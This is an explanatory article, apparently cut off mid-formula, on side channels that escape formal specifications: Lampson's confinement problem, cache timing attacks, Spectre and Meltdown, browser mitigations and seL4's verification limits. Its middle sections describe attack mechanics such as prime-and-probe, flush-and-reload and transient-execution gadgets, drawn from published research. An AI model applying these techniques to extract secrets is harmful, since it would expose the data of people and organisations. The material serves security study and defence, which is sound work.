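# Side channels: what systems do outside the abstraction of their formal specifications

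## What a formal specification describes and what it leaves out

A side channel is a path that carries information out of a computer program, though it wasn't built to do so. The most familiar one is time. If a program takes longer to process some secret keys than others, someone who times it can learn something about the key without reading it. Operating-system researchers described leaks of this kind in the early 1970s, and the Spectre and Meltdown attacks later showed that ordinary processors leak information through some of the features that make them fast.

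Side channels also occur in systems that engineers have proved correct. The operating-system kernel seL4 has machine-checked proofs that it keeps programs apart in memory, but Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) point out in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* that the method behind those proofs does not represent time. A proof of correctness compares a system with a specification, which covers only some aspects of the system. Attackers can use whatever the specification omits, and so can any automated search that keeps solutions that pass a check against it, whether or not anyone intended the search to do so.

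### Choosing what to describe

A formal specification states mathematically which behaviors a system may show. The implementation is the code or circuit that must satisfy it. *A Simple Approach* presents the specification as a contract between the user of a system and its implementer, which should contain everything the user must know to use the system and everything the implementer must know to build it. The specification counts as formal only if the question of whether an implementation satisfies it reduces to whether some assertion is provable.

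Whoever writes a specification has to choose which quantities to include before writing any mathematics. InformIT's *Using TLA+ to Write Specifications for an Asynchronous Interface*, a tutorial for the specification language TLA+, works through this choice for two devices that exchange data over wires. The sender puts a value on a line named val, signals on a second line, rdy, that the value is there, and waits for the receiver to acknowledge it on a third. The lines carry voltages, and voltages on different wires never change at precisely the same instant. The tutorial's specification ignores this and has val and rdy change together in one step.

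That keeps the specification short but leaves out a timing requirement. In a real device, the voltage on rdy must not change until the voltages on val have settled. An engineer could not learn this from the specification, and could build a device that satisfies every line of it but still fails. The tutorial says that "a specification is an abstraction" and that each omitted aspect is a potential source of error.

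In a narrower technical sense, an abstraction is the mapping from a machine's full state to the part that the specification covers. In the example, it keeps the logical values on the lines and discards the voltages. A system is functionally correct if, after this mapping, its inputs, outputs and visible state match those the specification prescribes.

Specifications often allow more than one behavior. A specification for sorting a list of people by age may permit either order for two people of the same age, and a program that always picks one of the two orders is correct. The general relation between such a program and its specification is called refinement. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison et al., 2023) describes refinement as a proof that the implementation exhibits only a subset of the abstract model's behaviors. Because the sorting specification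 doesn't mention running time, a program that runs a thousand times slower on some lists than on others refines it just as well as one that is uniformly fast.

### An instruction set without a clock

The most widely used specification in computing is probably the instruction set architecture, or ISA. It defines the interface between hardware and software by describing the registers, the memory, and the effect of each instruction on them. x86, Arm and RISC-V are the best-known families. Some official specifications are more mathematical than others. Reineke (2026) notes in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* that Arm has published a machine-readable, executable model of one of its architectures, whereas the x86 manuals from Intel and AMD rely on prose and pseudocode.

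The microarchitecture is the hardware that carries out the ISA's instructions. It includes caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data, and circuits that predict what a program will do next. The ISA doesn't describe any of this hardware. A load from memory may take a few cycles if the data is in a cache and hundreds if the processor must fetch it from main memory, and both are correct under the ISA.

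The omission is deliberate. Buckley and colleagues explain that it keeps code portable between processors and leaves manufacturers free to optimize. If an ISA fixed division at 32 cycles, a company that found a way to divide in ten could not sell the faster chip as compliant. The same freedom creates a security risk. Reineke observes that a future designer can, without breaking any ISA guarantee, add an optimization that makes existing programs leak. Manufacturers do not publish enough about their microarchitectures for programmers to work out the leaks themselves.

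Some manufacturers now state in their manuals that timing is left unspecified. Arm processors can offer a mode bit, DIT, and when it is set, certain instructions must take an amount of time that does not depend on the data in their registers. When the bit is off, according to Arm's *DIT, Data Independent Timing* (2024), the architecture "makes no statement about the timing properties", although many of these instructions probably still have constant timing in many situations. The omission therefore permits a leak without implying that there is one, and a programmer who has only the manual cannot tell whether one exists.

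### The confinement problem

The idea that a program might leak data through an effect nobody thought of as communication goes back to Lampson's three-page *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that someone else owns and that the customer has no reason to trust. Even if the system blocks all unauthorized access, the service can harm the customer by failing to perform as advertised or by passing the data to the service's owner. Unlike wrong outputs, a leak generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

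Lampson used the name "confinement problem" for the task of preventing such a service from transmitting information to anyone except its caller. He listed the ways he could think of for the service to leak data. It can store the data until its owner calls, write them to a file, or send a message. Less obviously, it can encode a few bits in the bill, because its owner must get a copy. If the system refuses to open a file for writing while another program reads it, the service can also signal by opening and closing files that its owner may open. Each file then acts as a shared yes-or-no variable. With three such files, one for the data and two to synchronize the sender and receiver, the service can transmit a stream of bits.

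Finally, the service can vary how much it computes and how much it reads from disk, and another program can detect the resulting change in the machine's performance. Other activity makes this signal noisy. Lampson noted that information theory can be used to design an encoding that gets a message through reliably as long as the service has any effect on performance, though the data rate may be very low.

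Lampson wrote that forbidding a confined program to call any other program would suffice, but he judged this impractical because even the implicit calls to the operating system that come with disk access can leak information. He proposed instead that the customer determine in advance what goes into channels such as the bill and the load on the machine, and that the operating system enforce this, if necessary by slowing the service down or generating unnecessary disk accesses. A customer willing to accept some leakage could settle for a limit on its rate. These measures require a list of the channels, and Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For the sake of argument, he treated his own examples as sufficient.

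Lampson reserved the term covert channel for paths not meant for communication at all, such as the load on the machine, and counted files and file locks separately as storage. Today a covert channel is any unintended flow of information that a sender uses deliberately, and a side channel is one through which a program leaks without cooperating. Heiser and colleagues illustrate the difference with two parties, one that holds a secret and one that should not learn it. The channel is covert if malicious code inside the first party sends the secret out, and it is a side channel if the second party infers the secret by watching the first do its normal work. The same mechanism can serve as either kind of channel. Covert channels are harder to defend against because the sender can shape its behavior to make the signal as clear as possible.

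Researchers also sort channels by how the receiver reads them. The receiver reads a storage channel from stored values, such as the state of a file lock, and a timing channel by measuring how long something takes. Buckley and colleagues report an objection from the early 1990s that this division reflects the attacker's method more than any fundamental difference, and much timing variation does come from state stored in the hardware. Heat, sound and power consumption can also carry information, usually to someone physically close.

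### A correct processor that leaks a divisor

A small example from Reineke shows the gap between correctness and secrecy precisely. His instruction set has registers and two instructions. `li` loads a fixed value into a register, and `div R3, R1, R2` divides the content of R1 by that of R2 and puts the result in R3. The example comes from *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2025), whose version also specifies that division by zero yields −1, as in RISC-V.

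The processor works in two stages. The first fetches and decodes an instruction in one cycle, and the second executes it. Executing li takes one cycle. Division takes 32 cycles, during which the first stage waits, unless the divisor is 0 or 1, when it takes one cycle. This shortcut makes sense because dividing by 1 returns the number unchanged and dividing by 0 returns a constant.

The definition of correctness for this processor uses ARCH for the part of the machine's state that the ISA mentions, and σ for a full state of the machine, including hidden hardware. The abstraction of σ is σ_ARCH. The function ISA maps one ARCH state to the next by executing one instruction, and the function IMPL maps one full state to the next by running the hardware for one cycle. An asterisk marks the whole sequence of states produced by applying a function repeatedly.

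The two sequences advance at different speeds, so something has to line them up. Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2023), in *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts*, use a retirement predicate for this, written φ. It is true in the cycles in which an instruction retires, meaning that the processor finishes it and commits its effects to the visible state. `IMPL*|φ(σ)` is the sequence of machine states with every cycle struck out in which φ is false. The processor complies with the ISA if, for every starting state σ:

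```
(a)  (IMPL*|φ(σ))_ARCH  =  ISA*(σ_ARCH)

(b)  (IMPL^i(σ))_ARCH  =  (IMPL^(i−1)(σ))_ARCH
     whenever IMPL^i(σ) does not satisfy φ
```

In words, the visible state changes only when instructions retire, and it goes through exactly the sequence that the ISA prescribes.

The two-stage processor meets both conditions. Each division that retires leaves the prescribed result in R3, and the registers do not change while the division unit works. The first stage increments the program counter (the register that holds the address of the next instruction) before the instruction retires, so the comparison has to use the address that belongs to the last retired instruction. In their 2023 example, a three-stage processor, Wang and colleagues obtain this address by subtracting 2 from the fetch counter.

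Suppose R2 holds a secret, R1 holds 0, and an observer can see in each cycle whether an instruction retires, but cannot see any register. Counting one cycle for the first stage, the runs look like this:

| Secret divisor in R2 | Result in R3 | Cycle in which the division retires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 42 | 0 | 33 |

Reineke compares the divisors 0 and 42. Comparing 1 with 42 shows the leak more clearly, because the result is 0 both times and only the timing reveals the secret. The observer learns only whether the divisor is one of the two special values, 0 and 1, and can't tell 0 from 1 or 2 from 8. How much this matters depends on the secret. If the divisor is drawn at random from all 32-bit numbers, the fast case occurs about once in two billion runs. But if the register holds the answer to a yes-or-no question, coded as 1 or 2, a single division reveals it.

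Conditions (a) and (b) place no limit on how much the timing can reveal. Under (a), the waiting cycles are removed before any comparison, and (b) allows any number of them as long as the visible state does not change. A divider that waited one cycle for every unit of the divisor would also satisfy both conditions, and its timing would reveal the divisor's exact value.

### Comparing two runs

A run that takes 33 cycles reveals something about the secret only because a run with a different secret would have taken 2. Checking secrecy therefore requires comparing two runs, whereas one can check functional correctness on each run separately.

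The standard definition is noninterference: changing a secret changes nothing that a given observer can see. Reineke represents the observer by a function ATK, the attacker model, that maps each state of the machine to what the attacker sees in that cycle. A program is noninterferent if, for any two starting states σ and σ′ that contain this program and differ only in secret data,

```
ATK(IMPL*(σ))  =  ATK(IMPL*(σ′))
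```

Buckley and colleagues compare two runs that start from the same global state except for the secret. This state includes the hidden hardware state, since otherwise a timing difference might come from leftover cache contents. With 1 and 42 as the secrets, the single-division program fails the test on the two-stage processor because the attacker sees an instruction retire in cycle 2 of one run and in cycle 33 of the other.

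Whether a program leaks through a side channel depends on the program, the hardware and the attacker together. One of Reineke's sample programs waits one second if a secret bit is set and a hundred seconds if it is not, then returns 42 either way. It leaks on any reasonable processor, so better hardware cannot remove every side channel. Another program multiplies its input by the secret and returns the product. Its running time reveals something about the secret if the processor has a shortcut for multiplication by zero, and may be constant if the processor has no such shortcut.

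Some attackers can only measure how long a whole program takes, possibly from across a network. Others share the victim's hardware and time their own memory accesses, and the strongest follow the victim's execution cycle by cycle. These differences matter for a program that does two divisions, one by 1 and one by 42, in an order that depends on a secret. The division unit is busy for 33 cycles in either order. If the pipeline fetches the second division while the first one runs, an attacker who times only the whole program learns nothing, but one who sees when each instruction retires learns the order. A claim that a system has no side channels therefore means little without a statement of what the attacker can observe.

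### When no rule is broken

Two kinds of failure are bugs in the usual sense, unlike the fast divider. The first is a violated specification. Wang and colleagues (2023) consider a hypothetical faulty processor that does not reset a register to zero when it executes the instruction CLR, as it should. The processor would violate its ISA, and a compliance check could detect the fault. The fault might also cause a leak, because the multiplier in their example takes longer for larger register values, so the duration of a later multiplication could reveal a number that CLR should have erased.

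A specification can also prescribe the wrong behavior. Suppose the designers of a control system needed division by zero to halt the program, but adopted an instruction set that defines the result as −1. A processor that returns −1 meets the specification and can be proved correct against it. The mistake is in the specification, and a reader who knows what the designers wanted can find it there.

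The fast divider returns the quotients that its specification requires and its designers want, but the specification contains no statement about time that the hardware could violate or a reviewer could call wrong. Side channels of this sort arise from omission, and some processors on sale have them. lowRISC, which maintains the open-source RISC-V core Ibex, documents a small configuration with a two-stage pipeline like Reineke's. According to Ibex's *Security Features*, the core completes a division by zero early unless software turns on a mode for data-independent timing, which also removes a shortcut for multiplication by zero or one. The numerical results are the same with the mode on or off, so a test that compares only registers and memory with the RISC-V instruction set cannot detect whether it is on.

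## How timing exposes hidden processor state: caches, Spectre and Meltdown

On the two-stage processor in Reineke's example, the time a division takes depends only on its divisor. On larger processors, how long an instruction takes also depends on what the machine did earlier, because caches and predictors keep traces of past activity. One program can therefore obtain information about another by timing its own instructions.

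### Reading a cache with a clock

Caches hold data in blocks called lines, usually 64 or 128 bytes long. Modern Intel processors typically have three levels of cache. Each core has its own first two levels, and all cores share the third. To read from memory, the processor searches the levels in order and goes to main memory only if none of them holds the data. The time differences can be tiny. *Spectre is here to stay* (McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) puts a read from the first level at about 3 cycles and one from the second at 12 or more. On a 3 GHz processor, a 9-cycle difference is 3 nanoseconds.

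A cache is small, so new data displace old data. An attack called prime-and-probe uses this to learn a victim's secret without reading the victim's memory. Suppose a cache has 256 places, each holding one line, and the address of a piece of data determines its place. The attacker's program first fills all 256 places with its own data. Then the victim runs and uses a secret byte, with the value 84, to select an entry from a table whose entries lie one line apart. The lookup brings one line into the cache and pushes out the attacker's data in place 84. When the attacker's program reads its own data again, 255 reads are fast and one is slow, and the position of the slow one reveals the secret byte.

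Real caches are messier because several lines compete for each place and other activity also displaces data. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) note in *Time Protection* that an attacker must also synchronize with the victim without the victim's cooperation. The leak may also be partial. In one of Reineke's examples, the lines are 32 bytes long and the secret is used as an address. The five lowest bits of an address only give the data's position within the line, so the attacker can learn only the other bits. If a secret byte selects one of 256 adjacent bytes under the same conditions, it picks one of eight lines, and the attacker learns three of its eight bits.

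A second method works if the attacker and the victim share some memory, such as a program library that the operating system loads once for both. The attacker removes a shared line from the cache, waits, and then times a read of it. A fast read means the victim used the line during the wait. The original Spectre and Meltdown experiments mainly used this method, which is called flush-and-reload.

The same reasoning applies to other hardware whose state depends on past activity. The processor translates a program's virtual addresses into physical ones and keeps recent translations in a small buffer, the TLB. If a victim's memory accesses evict the attacker's translations, the attacker's next accesses to those pages take longer, which shows roughly which pages the victim touched. A branch predictor records which way recent branches went. If a secret decided the direction of the victim's branch,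 and a branch in the attacker's program shares the same record, the speed of the attacker's branch depends on whether that record predicts it correctly. Ge and colleagues list demonstrated attacks on the TLB, the branch predictor and both the data and instruction caches. An operating system can counter these attacks by flushing or partitioning the components involved, where the hardware allows it.

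### Why a coarser clock does not close the channel

McIlroy and colleagues, who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine at Google, describe these channels with a simple formal model. A function R maps each hidden machine state to a visible state, like the abstraction from σ to σ_ARCH. Many hidden states map to the same visible state, so a program can store information in which of them the machine is in. Their example program takes a bit as input, uses it to put the machine into one of two hidden states, and then erases the bit from registers and memory. The final visible state is the same whether the bit was 0 or 1.

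If a machine implements its architecture correctly and offers no way to observe its hidden state, no program can recover a bit that another program left there. A clock provides a way to observe it, because the clock counts the hidden machine's steps, and the number of steps depends on the state in which the first program left the machine.

Untrusted programs can detect small timing differences even if they are given a coarser clock as a defense. Most programming languages offer clocks with a resolution of about 1,000 nanoseconds, far too coarse to show a single gap of 3 nanoseconds. But a program can set up the same cache state and repeat the same access many times before it reads the clock, so the small differences add up. With a gap of 3 nanoseconds, 334 repetitions produce a total difference of just over 1,000 nanoseconds. McIlroy and colleagues call this the amplification lemma, which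 gives the number of repetitions needed for any clock with a known average rate and a limit on how far it drifts.

The lemma assumes that the attacker can repeat an effect at will. McIlroy and colleagues argue informally that nearly all optimizations meet this assumption. An optimization that makes programs some percentage faster must keep working however long a program runs, so a program can trigger it any number of times. One that stopped after a few uses would save a fixed amount of time, which is negligible in a long run. This argument is persuasive for caches and predictors, but it does not cover every conceivable mechanism. Because repetition takes time, a coarse clock slows a leak even if it can't stop it.

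### Transient execution

Before 2018, timing attacks revealed only what a victim computed. Programmers could protect a key by writing constant-time code, in which the key never influences a branch or a memory address. Data that a program held in memory but did not use seemed safe. Spectre and Meltdown changed this by leaking data through instructions that, according to the ISA, the processor never executed.

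Fast processors can execute instructions out of order. While one instruction waits for data from main memory, the processor executes later ones whose inputs are ready. It tracks them in a reorder buffer, and their results become visible only when they retire, in program order.

If the instruction that has to wait is a branch, the processor doesn't know which instructions come next. It predicts the branch's direction from past behavior, saves a checkpoint of its registers, and continues along the predicted path. A correct prediction saves hundreds of cycles. After a wrong one, the processor restores the checkpoint and takes the other path, losing little more time than if it had waited. The processor can execute many instructions before the branch is resolved. In *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) inserted up to 188 simple instructions between a branch and the memory access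 that leaked data, and the attack still worked on an Intel laptop processor.

Instructions that the processor starts and then cancels are called transient. Canceling them undoes their effects on registers and memory, but they can still change the contents of caches, TLBs and predictors, as Intel's *Introduction to Speculative Execution Side Channel Methods* explains. ISA compliance does not require the processor to undo these changes, because condition (a) compares only the states in which an instruction retires, and transient instructions never retire.

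### Spectre and the bounds check

Kocher and colleagues explain the first variant of Spectre with two lines of code:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

The number x comes from an untrusted source, such as a user program that has called the operating system. The first line checks that x is a valid position in array1. The second reads the byte at that position and uses it to choose an entry in another array. Multiplying the byte by 256 spaces the entries so that each possible byte value has its own cache line.

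Suppose `array1` has 16 entries and the program has so far received only valid values of `x`, so the branch predictor predicts that the check will succeed. The program then receives an `x` so large that `array1[x]` would refer to a secret byte elsewhere in its memory, again with the value 84. The variable `array1_size` is not in the cache, so the comparison has to wait for main memory.

| Event | Visible state | Cache |
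|---|---|---|
| The processor predicts that the check will succeed | Unchanged | Holds no line of array2 |
| A transient read of `array1[x]` returns 84 | Unchanged | Holds no line of array2 |
| A second transient read uses 84 to choose an entry of array2 | Unchanged | Receives the line for 84 |
| The size arrives, the check fails, and the processor restores its registers | As if neither read had happened | Keeps the line for 84 |

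An attacker who then times accesses to the 256 possible cache lines finds one that is fast. The program contains no mistake. It checked x, found it out of range and, at the level of the ISA, skipped the second line of code. Reineke uses a variation of this program as an example of data that leak even though the program's execution does not logically depend on them.

Spectre also has features of both side channels and covert channels. As in a side channel, the victim program is not designed to leak the secret, but Ge and colleagues point out that the transient instructions act as the sender in a covert channel. These instructions encode the secret in the cache as clearly as a malicious program would.

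The second variant concerns indirect branches, which jump to an address that the program computes while running. The processor predicts the destination from a table of earlier jumps. To save space, the table stores only part of each address. McIlroy and colleagues report that 64-bit Intel processors used the lower 32 bits, so two branches in different places could share an entry. An attacker's jumps could therefore make the processor continue transiently at a point in the victim's code where the victim would never have jumped. Kocher and colleagues confirmed that one program could influence predictions for another on the same core of an Intel processor, but saw no such effect between cores.

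"Spectre Attacks: Exploiting Speculative Execution" demonstrated Spectre on three generations of Intel processors (Ivy Bridge, Haswell and Skylake), on AMD's Ryzen, and on several Arm-based Samsung and Qualcomm phone processors. Its unoptimized demonstration of the first variant read about 10 kilobytes per second on a Haswell laptop, but the paper gave no error rate. It also presented a JavaScript program that ran in Chrome and read private memory from the browser process it ran in.

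Hiding transient memory accesses from the cache would not stop every leak. Kocher and colleagues describe other traces, which they did not test. For example, a transient multiplication could keep the multiplier busy for a time that depends on the numbers being multiplied, which would delay the next multiplication. They conclude that virtually any observable effect of transient instructions can leak information.

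### Meltdown and the late permission check

In Spectre, the victim's own code transiently reads the secret from memory that the victim is allowed to use. Meltdown let an ordinary program read memory in the operating system's kernel that the program had no permission to access.

In January 2018, the major operating systems placed the kernel's memory in every program's address space. This made switching between a program and the kernel fast, because the address translations didn't have to change. A permission bit on each page prevented programs from reading kernel memory. If a program tried, the processor raised an exception, which normally ended the program. The kernel's part of the address space also included all of the machine's physical memory on Linux and OS X, and a large part of it on Windows. Anyone who could bypass the permission bit could therefore read other programs' data.

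Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, showed that Intel processors checked the permission bit while fetching the data, but raised the exception only when the load was about to retire. Before then, later instructions could receive the forbidden byte and use it to choose which of 256 cache lines to load. The exception then canceled all their results except the change in the cache.

Lipp and colleagues demonstrated the principle with a simple experiment that involved no secret data. Their program deliberately raised an exception just before a line of code that would read from page 84 of a 256-page array. The program never reached that line, but when they timed reads from all the pages afterwards, only page 84 was in the cache.

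In the full attack, the transient instructions race against the exception. If they lose, the forbidden value may appear as zero, so the program tries again and accepts zero only if no line turns up in the cache. Lipp and colleagues reproduced Meltdown on nine Intel processors, seven in laptops and desktops and two in rented cloud servers. They measured its speed on one of the desktop processors, a Core i7-6700K, by reading 12 megabytes of known kernel data:

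| How the program dealt with the exception | Rate | Bytes read wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Caught it and continued | 123 KB/s | 0.03% |
| Suppressed it with an Intel extension for memory transactions | 503 KB/s | 0.02% |

At the higher rate, copying 8 gigabytes of memory would take between four and five hours. The attack required no bug in the operating system and no cooperation from any other program.

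The attack failed on the AMD and Arm processors that Lipp and colleagues tried. The experiment with the unreachable line worked on both, so these processors also executed instructions past the exception. Lipp and colleagues could not tell whether the processors withheld the forbidden data or their own program was too slow to leak it before the exception took effect.

### "Operating to specification"

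The first news reports, on 3 January 2018, described a security hole in Intel's processors alone. *Intel Says Major Security Bug Also Affects Competitors ARM and AMD* (Pressman, 2018) reported that Intel conceded the vulnerability the same day and said that competing chips were affected too. In its public statement, Intel spoke of devices "operating as designed" and rejected the words "bug" and "flaw". It went further in its slides for financial analysts, *Side Channel Analysis Security issue* (2018), saying that "processors are operating to specification" and denying that the problem resulted from errata, the documented cases in which a chip departs from its published description. In a white paper that month, Intel (2018) said more cautiously that being susceptible does not imply that a processor works outside its intended functional specification.

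AMD said that differences in its architecture protected its processors from Meltdown, but not from Spectre's first variant. Arm published a list of affected designs. Most were vulnerable only to Spectre, but one, the Cortex-A75, was also vulnerable to Meltdown.

Intel's claim holds up for Spectre, because the ISA prescribes which instructions take effect after a branch, and the processors complied. McIlroy and colleagues agreed that these vulnerabilities "are not processor bugs" because they do not arise from errata, but called them fundamental design flaws. Intel and its critics could agree on the facts and still disagree about the word "flaw", since a design can meet its specification and still be bad.

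The manuals did mention speculation, but in terms that could mislead a programmer looking for protection. According to Intel's manual, certain instructions constrain speculative execution because the processor discards the results of speculatively executed instructions. Kocher and colleagues pointed out that this does not rule out speculation or leaks. Two other instructions, mfence and lfence, seemed to stop the attack in practice, but the manual did not define how they affected speculation. After reading a draft of the paper, Intel's engineers said they would revise the definition of lfence to say that it blocks speculative execution. This made hidden behavior part of the specification, because software now needed to rely on it.

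The processor's behavior is harder to justify in Meltdown than in Spectre. Spectre bypasses a comparison written by a programmer, and the processor has no information about which comparisons guard secrets. Meltdown bypasses the processor's own check of a permission bit, which exists to keep programs away from the kernel's data. Lipp and colleagues note that hardware manufacturers recommended this form of isolation. An operating-system developer who read the manual could reasonably conclude that a program without permission would not obtain the data.

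During a Meltdown attack, the processor still obeys the literal rule that a forbidden read must raise an exception. The forbidden byte never reaches a register that the program can inspect. Lipp and colleagues agree that no security problem arises at the architectural level. Intel and AMD describe x86 in prose and pseudocode, so no formal text settles whether the permission bit guarantees an exception or guarantees secrecy. AMD's processors implement the same instruction set and, by AMD's account, do not leak in this way, which suggests that a processor could comply with the specification whether or not it was vulnerable to Meltdown.

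Intel's processors seem to have met their functional specification while failing to keep user programs from learning kernel data, which was the purpose of the permission bit. A fully formal ISA specification would not by itself have changed this, because it could have required the exception and the processors would still have met it. Only a property that compares two runs with different kernel data, such as noninterference, would have ruled out Meltdown.

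### Isolation by programming language

Chrome used to rely on JavaScript's memory safety to separate some of the code it ran. A JavaScript program cannot read outside the objects it has created, because the language implementation enforces checks, such as testing an array index against the array's length. Code from two websites could therefore share a process and its address space without access to each other's data. Researchers have also built operating systems in which programs share an address space and only the language isolates them from each other.

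Spectre undermines this arrangement because many of the checks are branches, which a processor can mispredict. McIlroy and colleagues concluded that in most languages with a clock, running on most current processors, someone can write a well-typed procedure that reads any bit in the memory of its own process. They call this procedure the universal read gadget. Array bounds checks are the simplest to exploit, but the processor can also transiently bypass checks on the type of an object, the number of arguments to a function, or the target of a method call. It may then treat a number supplied by the attacker as a memory address.

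They built working examples in C++, JavaScript and WebAssembly, a low-level language for browsers. With a precise clock, a C++ version of the first variant leaked more than 1 kilobyte per second with 99.99% accuracy. In JavaScript with a coarse clock, the rate was above 10 bytes per second. The claim about most languages generalizes from these cases and from an analysis of common language features. The argument would not apply to a language without any clock, but clocks are hard to remove. A program can make its own by letting one thread count while another works, as Kocher and colleagues did in Chrome. Chrome's developers therefore temporarily stopped JavaScript threads from sharing memory.

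McIlroy and colleagues also tried to repair V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and measured the cost on Octane, a set of JavaScript benchmarks:

| Measure | Protects against | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier instruction at every branch | First variant | 2.8× |
| Replacing indirect jumps with a sequence that avoids the usual predictor | Second variant | 1.52× |
| Masking array indices | First variant, array bounds only | 10% |
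| Masking all reads that depend on a check | First variant, including type checks | 19% |

With masking, the program keeps the branch but also computes a number that is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails, and multiplies the index or address by it. In the model used by McIlroy and colleagues, the processor may guess the direction of a branch but not the result of a multiplication, so on a wrongly predicted path the read goes to position 0, where there is nothing secret. They sketch a proof that if all such reads are masked, every address the program reads transiently is either 0 or one that it could also read in an ordinary run.

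That proof holds for a model in which processors mispredict branches, but processors also make other predictions. In an attack called variant 4, the processor guesses that a read and an earlier write concern different addresses, and executes the read first. If the guess is wrong, the read transiently returns an old value, such as a number where the program has just stored an address. To defend against this in software, a compiler would have to assume that any write might be invisible to the reads that follow. McIlroy and colleagues found no workable way to do this, although their own variant 4 attack succeeded at most 20% of the time.

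Masking was also fragile in practice. The extra arithmetic never changes the result of an ordinary run, so it appears redundant to a compiler. During the project, an engineer added an optimization to V8 that unintentionally removed the protections.

Chrome's developers eventually stopped relying mainly on software defenses and put code from different websites into separate processes, which the hardware keeps apart. This boundary was stronger, but Meltdown had just shown that hardware-enforced boundaries could leak too.

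### Fixes and later disclosures

Operating systems closed most of the Meltdown vulnerability quickly because a suitable patch, KAISER, already existed. Researchers had developed it to stop other side channels from revealing where the kernel lies in memory. It removes nearly all kernel memory from the address space of ordinary programs, so a forbidden address no longer maps to any memory. Lipp and colleagues confirmed that it blocked Meltdown on Linux, except in a few small areas of kernel memory that x86 processors need to keep mapped. They also considered hardware changes, but turning off out-of-order execution would make processors far too slow, and making each read wait for its permission check would slow down every memory access. They preferred reserving one half of the address space for the kernel, so that the processor could detect a forbidden address at once. Intel's later processors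 block Meltdown in hardware.

Spectre has no comparable fix. Manufacturers have restricted how far one program can influence predictions for another, and have added switches and barrier instructions against variant 4. Protection against variant 1 still depends largely on software that places barriers or masks at the dangerous points. Kocher and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no one could know whether a piece of code was safe across existing processors, let alone future ones. They called for instruction sets to define what a processor may and may not reveal.

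Researchers kept finding leaks in parts of the processor that earlier fixes did not address. In *Fallout*, Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues (2019) found one in the store buffer, which holds data on its way from the processor to memory. An ordinary program could exploit this leak to reconstruct what the kernel had just written. They also identified a new cause of transient execution, the microcode assist, in which the processor hands a rare and complicated case to an internal routine.

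Three disclosures from 2025 concern processors designed or patched long after Spectre became public. In May, researchers at ETH Zurich announced the Branch Privilege Injection attack. Intel had added hardware to keep predictions learned in ordinary programs separate from those used in the kernel, but the predictor updates its records with a delay. If the processor switches to the kernel before an update finishes, it can record an ordinary program's prediction with the kernel's privileges. In July, AMD disclosed transient scheduler attacks, in which the timing of instructions can reveal data from another context under particular conditions. In September, the Zurich group published VMScape, which affects several generations of AMD processors and some from Intel. It lets a virtual machine rented from a cloud provider influence predictions in the host software that runs it, and read that software's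 memory. Manufacturers and operating-system developers responded to all three with microcode or software updates.

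## What the seL4 proofs cover and what still leaks

seL4 runs on the same processors as other operating systems and therefore inherits their caches and predictors. It is a microkernel, which means that it provides only a few services, such as threads, memory protection and message passing, and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. Because the kernel is so small, researchers could prove properties of its actual code. They also wrote down what they had assumed, so it is possible to find the places where the proofs stop describing the machine.

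### From security properties to machine code

The proofs link four descriptions of the kernel. The first and most general consists of security properties. Integrity means that no program can change data without permission, and confidentiality means that none can read or infer it without permission. The second is the abstract specification, 4,970 lines written for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that describe what each kernel operation does. The third is the C code that implements this specification, which had 8,830 lines in 2013. The fourth is the binary, the instructions that a compiler produces from the C code and that the processor runs.

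Researchers linked the specification and the C code in 2009 with a proof of functional correctness, which took about 25 person-years. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4* (2013), write this refinement relation as

```
execution(C, s, as)  ⊆  execution(A, s, as)
```

Here, *C* is the code, *A* is the specification, *s* is any starting state and *as* is any sequence of transitions. Each side is a set of observable states the system can reach.

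Proofs of integrity (2011) and confidentiality (2013) followed. Both are about the abstract specification, which is much easier to reason about than C, and the 2009 result extends them to the C code. Refinement does not preserve every definition of confidentiality, so the researchers chose one that it does preserve. *From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) reports about 150,000 lines of proof for functional correctness, 10,149 for integrity and 27,756 for confidentiality. An automatic tool checks the compiler's output against the C code, so users do not have to trust the compiler.

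The whole chain exists for only a few versions of the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* gave this status in May 2026 for the main architectures:

| Architecture | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit (i.MX 6 board) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Arm, 64-bit | Yes | In progress | Not yet | Not listed |
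| x86, 64-bit | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The RISC-V entry may be incomplete, since *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced a proof for the binary. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, also lists compilation as proved for that architecture. On x86, the architecture used in most laptops and many servers, seL4's code has been proved correct except for the fast path, a specially optimized route through the kernel, but there is no proof that the kernel keeps data secret.

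### A theorem about partitions

The confidentiality theorem of 2013 is a form of noninterference for a system divided into partitions, each of which contains some programs, their memory and the data that the kernel keeps for them. Murray and colleagues assume a single processor and trusted hardware in a physically secure place. Once the system has started, every program may be malicious, and all of them may cooperate. The attacker knows the configuration and all the code, including the kernel's, and lacks only the contents of other partitions. It may execute any instructions and attempt any system call. Timing channels are out of scope.

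A useful system has to allow some communication between partitions, so a policy lists which partitions may send information to which others. The policy can be intransitive. For example, it might let data flow from an internet connection to a malware filter, and from the filter to an office network, but not directly from the internet connection to the office network.

Murray and colleagues reduce the theorem to a condition on single steps. For a partition p, `s ~p t` means that the states s and t agree on everything that p can directly learn about, and `s ~sched t` means that they agree on the scheduler's data, including whose turn it is. Let r be the partition that is running, and let s′ and t′ be any states that follow s and t after one step. Then for all reachable states s and t:

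```
if    s ~p t   and   s ~sched t,
and   s ~r t   in case the policy lets r send to p,
then  s′ ~p t′
```

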